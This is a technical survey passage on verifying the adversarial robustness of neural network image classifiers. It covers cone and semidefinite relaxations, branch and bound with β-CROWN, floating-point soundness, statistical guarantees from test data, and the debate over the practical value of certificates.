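Maleki and colleagues sought a compromise between linear and semidefinite programs. They keep the triangles and add variables for at most 32 selected products per hidden layer, favouring products that involve unstable units with wide ranges and a large influence on the margin. If p stands for the product of two values, and s and t for their squares, they require p² ≤ st instead of imposing a condition on the whole matrix. This gives a second-order cone program, which takes much less computation to solve than a semidefinite program.

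For an MNIST network at ε = 0.1, they report:

| Method | Certified accuracy | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear relaxation | 12.31% | not reported |
| Cone program | 52.31% | 0.31 |
| Semidefinite program | 86.15% | 328.98 |
| Not broken by PGD | 90.00% | – |

The network had been trained on a semidefinite bound, which favours the semidefinite verifier and probably makes the linear one look worse than usual. On an MNIST convolutional network at ε = 0.01, certified accuracy rose from 0% with the linear relaxation to 86.67% with the cone program. The linear baseline seems weak, since the dual certified about 65% of images for Salman and colleagues' ordinary network at twice that ε, though the architectures differed. The improvement over a well-tuned linear verifier may therefore be smaller.

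### Splitting units into cases

Branch and bound removes the relaxation error by treating an unstable unit's on and off states as separate cases. In each case, a linear equation describes the unit exactly. The verifier computes a bound for each case, sets aside the cases with positive bounds and splits another unit in the rest.

In the test network, it starts with the first unit:

| Case | Lower bound on the margin |
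|---|---|
| No split | −0.5 |
| Unit 1 off | 0.5 |
| Unit 1 on | −0.5 |
| Unit 1 on, unit 2 off | 0.5 |
| Both units on | 0.5 |

If unit 1 is off, z₁ is 0 and z₂ is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5 and this case needs no further work. If unit 1 is on, the relaxation still allows z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1 at the input (1, 1), which gives a margin of −0.5. The verifier therefore splits unit 2 in this case only. The margin is 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ with unit 2 off and 2.5 − 2x₁ with both units on, and both expressions are at least 0.5.

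The three final cases cover every permitted input, so they prove that the true minimum is 0.5. Checking every combination would have taken four cases, so the saving here is small. It can be enormous in a large network, where one positive bound may certify all combinations of the units not yet split.

The same search can find attacks, because the solution for each case includes an input that the verifier can test on the real network.

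Mixed-integer programming hands the search to a general-purpose solver. Each unstable unit gets a variable d that must be 0 or 1:

$$z\ge0,\qquad z\ge a,\qquad z\le ud,\qquad z\le a-\ell(1-d).$$

Setting d = 1 forces z = a, and setting d = 0 forces z = 0. If d can take any value between 0 and 1, the conditions reduce to the triangle. The solver can therefore start with the linear program from earlier sections and split units only where necessary.

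### Fast bounds for each case

General solvers are slow on large networks, so newer verifiers bound the cases with backward passes on a graphics processor. A backward pass must also use the condition that defines the case, because without it a split can make the bound worse. For the margin over B, 2.5 + z₁ − z₂, the bound without any split is 0.5 with a suitable slope. If unit 1 is on, replacing z₁ with a₁ and z₂ with its upper line gives

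$$1.5+0.5x_1+1.5x_2,$$

which falls to −0.5 at the input (−1, −1). But a₁ is −2 at that input, so the unit is off there and the input doesn't belong to this case.

β-CROWN fixes this with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. Since a₁ is never negative in this case, subtracting βa₁ still leaves a valid lower bound. With β = 1, the expression becomes 1.5 − 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, and its minimum is 0.5.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these multipliers with optimised slopes. It first tries to certify an image without splitting, then runs branch and bound on the margins still uncertified. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same framework with a different bound. In this version, each new case starts from the multipliers of the case it was split from, so a few gradient steps are enough.

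α,β-CROWN won the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) every year from 2021 to 2024. Teams in the competition run their verifiers on a shared set of networks and properties under time limits, and incorrect answers carry a heavy penalty.

Maleki and colleagues compared α,β-CROWN with their cone program on convolutional MNIST networks with certified training. The table shows percentages of 300 test images.

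| Training | ε in training | ε in testing | Cone program | α,β-CROWN | Not broken by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter's dual | 0.1 | 0.1 | 69.67 | 70.00 | 72.33 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.1 | 0.1 | 94.33 | 93.67 | 94.67 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.1 | 0.15 | 8.00 | out of memory | 32.00 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.3 | 0.3 | 83.33 | 83.33 | 85.67 |

When ε is the same in training and testing, both verifiers come within three points of the attack's result. The gap widens to 24 points when the CROWN-IBP network trained at ε = 0.1 is tested at ε = 0.15. A larger perturbation set makes more units unstable, and each unstable unit can double the number of cases.

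The two verifiers' results differ by only one or two images. α,β-CROWN would settle every image given unlimited time and memory, so its results here also depend on the limits of 120 seconds per property and 12 gigabytes of GPU memory. The comparison shows that the cone program is competitive under these limits, but not that it is generally stronger.

Branch and bound works much better when the initial bound is tight. Chiu and colleagues showed this for ℓ2 perturbations, which CROWN handles poorly because it bounds each unit's range separately. In the three-class network with an ℓ2 limit of 1, the pairs (a₁, a₂) fill a circle of radius 1.41. Separate ranges enclose this circle in a square whose corners are 2 from the centre. For n units, the corners can be √n times as far from the centre as the farthest point the units can reach.

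Their method keeps the shape that the weights produce from the input set and uses it to find better linear bounds. It also avoids solving a full semidefinite program by replacing the matrix condition with a stricter one that is easier to check. The table shows verified accuracy, with average seconds per image in brackets.

| Network and ℓ2 radius | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | New bound | New bound with branch and bound | Not broken by PGD |
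|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.15 | 3% (2) | 29.5% (109) | 69% (10) | 86.5% (27) | 98% |
| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.25 | 0% (2) | 2.5% (147) | 90.5% (4) | 96.5% (7) | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 8/255 | 5% (2) | 24% (105) | 51.5% (21) | 61.5% (40) | 75.5% |

For the adversarially trained network, β-CROWN used nearly all of its 150 seconds on most images and certified almost none. The new bound certified 90.5% of images without splitting. These networks had no certified training, so the results also show that a good enough verifier can sometimes make up for the lack of it, at least for small networks and ℓ2 perturbations.

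### Rounding errors

All these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of each operation. A bound computed as slightly positive may therefore be negative in exact arithmetic.

Suppose a lower bound is the sum

$$-16{,}777{,}216-1+16{,}777{,}216+0.5=-0.5.$$

In single precision, which stores about seven significant digits, the first subtraction gives −16,777,216 because the computer cannot store −16,777,217. Adding the other two numbers from left to right gives 0.5, so the computer wrongly reports a certificate. Rounding errors in real networks are usually far smaller, but they can still change the sign of a margin close to zero, and an attacker can look for inputs where this happens.

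Outward rounding fixes this. After each operation, the verifier rounds down when it computes a lower bound and up when it computes an upper bound. In the example, the first subtraction then gives −16,777,218 and the final result is −1.5, which is lower than necessary but is a valid lower bound.

Outward rounding makes the bound valid for the network in exact arithmetic, but the network in use also rounds its own calculations, so its logits can depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. To cover the network as it runs, the verifier must also widen each unit's range by the largest rounding error its calculation could produce. Salman and colleagues note that DeepZ and DeepPoly account for rounding, but many fast verifiers do not.

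Another problem is that solvers for linear, cone and semidefinite programs usually satisfy the constraints only to within a small tolerance. For a linear program, the verifier can deal with this by taking the approximate slopes from the solver, moving any outside the interval from 0 to 1 back into it, and recomputing J with outward rounding. By weak duality, errors in the solver's answer can then make the bound looser but not false.

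Tjandraatmadja and colleagues set very small weights in their convolutional networks to zero because the linear programs caused numerical problems. A certificate for the altered network covers the original only if the verifier also bounds the effect of removing those weights.

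## What the guarantee covers on training data, test data and new inputs

A certificate applies only to one network and the inputs within ε of one point, so the significance of a set of certificates depends on where the points come from. Certificates for the training set do not extend to the new inputs the network receives in use, and an input without a label needs a different check.

### Examples with known labels

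Wong and Kolter state the guarantee for a labelled example as Corollary 1. Let Jᵢ be the lower bound on the true class's margin over wrong class i across all inputs within ε of the example. If Jᵢ ≥ 0 for every wrong class, the network classifies all these inputs correctly, because the true class's logit is never below any other.

This condition allows a tie. Suppose the constant in the margin over B in the three-class network is 2 instead of 2.5. At ε = 1, the bounds are 0.5 for the margin over A and 0 for the margin over B, so the condition holds. But at the permitted input (1, −1), the true class and class B both have a logit of 1.5, and a program that breaks ties in favour of B misclassifies the input. The condition should therefore be Jᵢ > 0, which matches Wong and Kolter's explanation in words.

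The share of training examples that fail this test is the certified training error. No attack within ε can make the network misclassify a larger share of those examples, even if the attacker knows the weights. This holds only if the bounds are computed from the final weights. The running average printed during a training pass combines bounds from different versions of the weights, so it is not a guarantee for any one network.

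The proof does not depend on whether an example was used in training, so the bound also holds for test examples whose labels are known. Wong and Kolter's MNIST network has a certified error of 5.82% on 10,000 test digits, so no attack with ε = 0.1 can cause more than 582 errors on them.

### Why certified training error proves little about new data

Wong and Kolter's smallest experiment shows that a perfect result on training data may not carry over to new inputs. They placed twelve random points in a unit square, at least 0.16 apart, and gave each a random label. A network trained on the robust loss with ε = 0.08 reached a certified error of zero on these points. The certificates apply only inside twelve small squares around the points, which cover at most 12 × 0.16² ≈ 31% of the unit square. If new points were also labelled by a fair coin toss, any classifier would get about half of them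 wrong.

Wong and Kolter meant this example only to illustrate the method, and real labels are not random. But training always selects weights for their performance on the training examples, so the certified error on those examples is biased downward. The certificates do not measure this bias.

### What an untouched test set adds

A test set that played no part in training doesn't have this bias. Let p be the certified error over the whole population from which the examples come, and p̂ the certified error on n independent test examples. Each test example either counts as an error or doesn't, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the test set looks better than the population by t or more:

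$$\Pr(\hat p\le p-t)\;\le\;e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with n = 10,000 gives t = √(ln 20 / 20,000) = 0.0122. For the MNIST network, p is therefore at most 5.82% + 1.22%, or about 7.0%, with 95% confidence. Because Hoeffding's inequality allows for any error rate, it is loose for rates near zero. An exact binomial calculation lowers the limit to about 6.2%.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that a network's expected accuracy on new examples is at least its certified accuracy over the population, however an attacker perturbs those examples within ε, even at random or differently for each one. They assume that a perturbation within ε never changes an input's true class. The definition of adversarial risk makes the same assumption, because it keeps the label fixed while the input changes.

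A smaller test set needs a larger allowance. It grows from 1.2 to 5.5 percentage points with 500 images, a common number when verification is slow, and to 7.1 points with 300. Small differences between verifiers on such samples hold for those images but are weak evidence about new ones.

The calculation also fails if anyone used the test set to choose the network. Kaulen and colleagues selected each of their networks from 300 training runs by its results on the test set. If those 300 candidates had been fixed in advance, an allowance of 2.1 percentage points on 10,000 images would cover all of them. A search that uses earlier results to pick later settings needs a larger allowance or, more simply, fresh test data. For MNIST, Wong and Kolter used the default learning rate and report no further tuning, so the test set probably had little influence on their choice of network.

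Finally, new inputs have to come from the same population as the test data. A network tested on scanned digits has no such guarantee for digits photographed with a phone, even without an attacker.

### Bounds from training data alone

Statistical learning theory tries to do without the test set. It asks how much better any network of a given kind can do on its training data than on the population. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, note that analyses of linear and semidefinite defences usually concentrate on training error and have no guarantee of this type. They extend a standard result to adversarial risk. If the loss lies between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every network f in a chosen class satisfies

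$$\tilde R(f)\;\le\;\tilde R_n(f)+2B\,\mathfrak R+3B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here R̃ is the adversarial risk over the population and R̃ₙ is its average over the n training examples. The middle term contains the Rademacher complexity of the worst-case losses,

$$\mathfrak R=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)\Big],$$

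where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. It measures how closely some network in the class can match its losses to random signs. A class that can fit noise has a high complexity, and a good result on training data then means less.

For the zero-one loss, the certified training error is at least R̃ₙ, so it can replace R̃ₙ in the inequality. With 60,000 MNIST images and 95% confidence, the last term is only 1.7 percentage points, so how useful the bound is depends on the complexity term.

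Yin and colleagues analyse this for linear classifiers with weights w, d inputs and n training examples. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. If the Euclidean length of w is at most W, the sum of absolute weights can still reach W√d, and the attack adds at most εW√(d/n) to the complexity. They prove that this bound is tight up to a constant factor. If the sum of absolute weights is at most W, the attack adds at most εW/√n. For MNIST, with 784 pixels, the second limit makes the extra term 28 times smaller.

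A similar √d appears for neural networks if the only limit is on the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms (the most that each matrix can stretch a vector). For ordinary risk, a known bound depends on d only through a logarithm. Yin and colleagues remove the √d for networks with one hidden layer, using the semidefinite bound of Raghunathan and colleagues and limiting the sum of absolute weights in the first layer. Wong and Kolter's training also pushes many first-layer weights towards zero, so a comparable result for the linear programming bound seems plausible, but Yin and colleagues' theorem does not cover it.

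For the 60,000 MNIST images, that theorem gives a complexity term of about 40 even with the most favourable weights, which is far too large to be useful because an error rate cannot exceed 1. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) describes the bounds of the time as vacuous in many settings. Zhao (2026) similarly writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that bounds of this type may be valid but numerically loose for networks that fit their training data exactly.

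Another objection, from *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), is that a theorem about a surrogate loss, such as the semidefinite one, cannot bound the gap between adversarial risk on training data and on the population. This is a fair criticism if the aim is to explain the gap, but it matters less for certification, because the theorem still bounds the population's adversarial risk by the certified training error plus the other terms.

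### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), studied a model simple enough to solve. An input has d coordinates and belongs to one of two classes. Each coordinate equals its class mean plus independent Gaussian noise. The noise is low enough that one training example is enough to learn a classifier that is accurate on unperturbed inputs, but achieving low error against an ℓ∞ attacker requires on the order of √d examples.

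A rough calculation shows where the √d comes from. Suppose each coordinate has a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation about d^(1/4). A natural classifier weights each coordinate by its average over n training examples, after reversing the signs of those in the second class. Each weight is then 1 plus sampling noise of about d^(1/4)/√n. The 1s add up to a margin of about d, from which the attacker subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With one example, the noise dominates the weights and the attacker subtracts about ε·d^(5/4), which exceeds the margin unless ε is tiny. The noise in each weight shrinks to about 1 only when n reaches about √d.

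√d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 390 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Real images are not Gaussian, so these figures are not estimates of how much data a network needs. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) conclude from this and related results that robust training generally needs both more data and more parameters.

Some of the extra data may not need labels. The adversarial error is at most the clean error plus the share of inputs whose prediction can be changed by a small perturbation, and measuring that share takes no labels. This fits the title of *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019).

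Adversarial training leaves a large gap between training and test accuracy under attack. Yin and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 network with about 96% accuracy under PGD on its training images and 47% on test images. For later methods, *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* reports about 80% on training images and 60% on test images. Certified error may behave differently because training on a bound restricts the network more, but when Wong and colleagues made their MNIST network too wide, overfitting raised its certified error.

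### Checking an input without a label

In use, an input arrives without a label, and an attacker may already have altered it. For this case, Wong and Kolter's Corollary 2 replaces the true class with the predicted one. The verifier computes a lower bound on the predicted class's margin over each other class, valid for all inputs within ε of the received input x. If all these bounds are positive, the network assigns all those inputs the same class as x. So x is not an adversarial example, meaning a misclassified input that an attacker made by changing a correctly classified one by at most ε per coordinate.

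To prove this, suppose an attacker made x from x* by changing each coordinate by at most ε. Then x* lies within ε of x. The certificate shows that the network gives the same class to every input within ε of x, including x*. If that class is right for x*, it is right for x too, and the attack has failed.

A system can therefore accept inputs that have a certificate and flag the rest for a person to examine. Within the stated ε, this detector flags every adversarial example. An attacked image can be accepted with a wrong label only if the network already misclassified the original. The MNIST network misclassifies 1.80% of clean test images, so at most that share can be accepted with a wrong label after an attack, compared with up to 5.82% without the detector. A looser bound would not raise the 1.80%, but the system would flag more inputs.

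### False alarms

Wong and Kolter do not report the alarm rate on clean images, but their published MNIST figures put it between 4.02% and 5.82%. The certified error of 5.82% includes the 1.80% of images that the network misclassifies and the 4.02% that it classifies correctly but without a certificate. All of the correctly classified images without a certificate cause alarms. A misclassified image may have a certificate for its wrong class, in which case it causes no alarm. The alarm rate is probably near the top of the range, since Wong and Kolter observed that misclassified images tend to lie closer to the decision boundary.

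The same subtraction works for the networks that De Palma trained with distillation. All figures are percentages of clean test images.

| Network | ε | Clean error | Certified error | Alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Wong and Kolter | 0.1 | 1.80 | 5.82 | 4.02 to 5.82 |
| CIFAR-10, De Palma | 2/255 | 18.41 | 35.57 | 17.16 to 35.57 |
| CIFAR-10, De Palma | 8/255 | 44.82 | 64.95 | 20.13 to 64.95 |

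A person would have to look at at least a sixth of all ordinary CIFAR-10 images. That share would be higher in a live system, because De Palma's certificates come from running branch and bound for up to ten minutes per image.

An attacker can also cause alarms on purpose, even for an example with a certificate. In the three-class network at ε = 1, the input (0, 0) has a certificate, so no permitted change alters its class. If the attacker submits (1, −1) instead, the network still predicts the true class, but the detector receives only the new input and checks everything within 1 of it. That includes (2, −2), where the margin over B is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, so (1, −1) has no certificate and the system raises an alarm.

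To rule this out, the original example must be robust to changes of 2ε, since the attacker and the detector each move up to ε. The linear program certifies (0, 0) up to about ε = 1.17, so such alarms are impossible there if both use an ε below about 0.58. For their MNIST network, Wong and Kolter computed the largest ε at which each test image has a certificate. Robust training raised this distance from around 0.007 to around 0.1 for correctly classified images, so an attacker with ε = 0.1 could probably trigger alarms on many of them.

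Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can exploit failed checks to make a model less useful. The detector prevents bounded attacks from causing wrong answers, but it can't guarantee that the system will give an answer.

### Certified predictions can be wrong

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can still be wrong. For example, a classifier that labels every image "7" has a certificate for every input at every ε, yet it misclassifies about nine digits in ten.

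A certificate can also be valid for a wrong prediction caused by an attack. Suppose an attacker can change each input of the three-class network by up to 4, but the defender checks only changes of up to 1. The attacker changes (0, 0) to (1, −4). For all inputs within 1 of this new point, the first hidden unit is off and the second is on, with an output of at least 3. Class B then leads the original class by at least 0.5 and class A by 1, so the defender certifies the wrong class.

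Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) base much of their criticism in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* on such cases. They argue that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of class, which may be from a wrong class back to the right one. A certificate alone therefore does not show whether somebody has already attacked the input.

This is compatible with Corollary 2, which assumes a limit on the attacker. Cullen and colleagues accept that an attack within the certified distance does not change the prediction. The defender should therefore choose ε based on what an attacker could do, rather than report the largest certified distance for each input and treat any positive number as reassuring.

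### Attacks outside the perturbation set

The ℓ∞ limit excludes many changes that a person would barely notice. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel can turn a white pixel black, a change of 1.0 where the MNIST certificates allow 0.1. Wong and Kolter say their method does not cover small rotations and translations, or attacks like the specially made glasses that fooled face recognition. Mangal and colleagues list further physical attacks, including printed T-shirts and patches that make a vehicle's software mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

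Even a change in brightness can lie outside the set. Changing one MNIST pixel by 0.2 exceeds the limit of 0.1, but changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 does not. The second change has 14 times the Euclidean length of the first. Cullen and colleagues give the general rule for converting a certificate from one norm to another. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius ε also covers every change with a Euclidean length of up to ε, but it misses some changes of any greater length.

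The method can sometimes be extended to other sets of perturbations, such as rotations. A verifier can treat the angle as the unknown, find the lowest and highest brightness of each pixel over a small range of angles, and use those values as the starting bounds for the network. Mangal and colleagues cite several systems that put an ℓp limit on the parameters of such a transformation, and so reuse the mathematics of ℓp certificates.

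But somebody must still define the set, and Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can specify in general when two images have the same meaning, at least not formally enough to certify robustness. A second neural network could judge the similarity, but an attacker might then fool both networks at once, which would make the proof worthless.

### Whether the certificates are worth their cost

Mangal and colleagues defended ℓp certificates in 2023, while admitting that few practitioners used them. They regard robustness to small ℓp changes as a minimum requirement, since a network that fails under tiny changes is unlikely to be safe against larger ones. They also value certification because it ends the contest between attacks and defences within the chosen set of changes. They think it is mainly useful together with certified training, because verifying networks trained in other ways takes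 too long.

Mangal and colleagues deny that accuracy and robustness must conflict. Suppose examples of different classes always lie at least 2ε apart, which earlier work found to hold on standard datasets. A classifier can then give each example's class to all points less than ε from that example. Regions of different classes don't overlap, so the classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to every change smaller than ε. Mangal and colleagues also cite a stronger result by Leino, a co-author, that some accurate and robust function has certificates that are easy to compute from a limit on how fast its output changes. These results prove that good classifiers exist, but not that training will find one, and Leino's construction may need a larger network than robustness alone would.

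Cullen and colleagues argued the opposite in 2025, warning of "security theater", in which users neglect other protections because of the word "guarantee". Certified distances are often too small to cover all imperceptible changes, and researchers rarely say how a distance compares with the spacing of real data. Certificates may also help an attacker, who can skip the certified region and search outside it. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This gives little protection in the white-box setting, where the attacker can compute the certificates anyway.

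Cullen and colleagues also consider two replies. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They agree, but think a false sense of security could cancel the benefit. The second is that researchers write for specialists and cannot be held responsible for what the public believes. Cullen and colleagues respond that specialists pass these claims on to people who do not know the conditions attached.

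Their argument is strong on how researchers describe certificates, but weaker on what a defender can learn from one. They claim that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a defender can act on. This seems backwards if the verifier is sound and the attacker is limited to ε, because a certificate then proves that the attacker has not changed the prediction. The absence of a certificate proves nothing, since at least 4% of clean MNIST images lack one.

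De Palma wrote in 2026 that verifiability still significantly reduces standard performance. His certified CIFAR-10 students had about 7 percentage points less clean accuracy than their teachers at ε = 2/255, and 23 points less at 8/255. The smaller loss is reasonable where one undiscovered attack could do serious harm. At 8/255, the classifier mislabels about 45% of ordinary images, which few applications could accept even with a proof of robustness.
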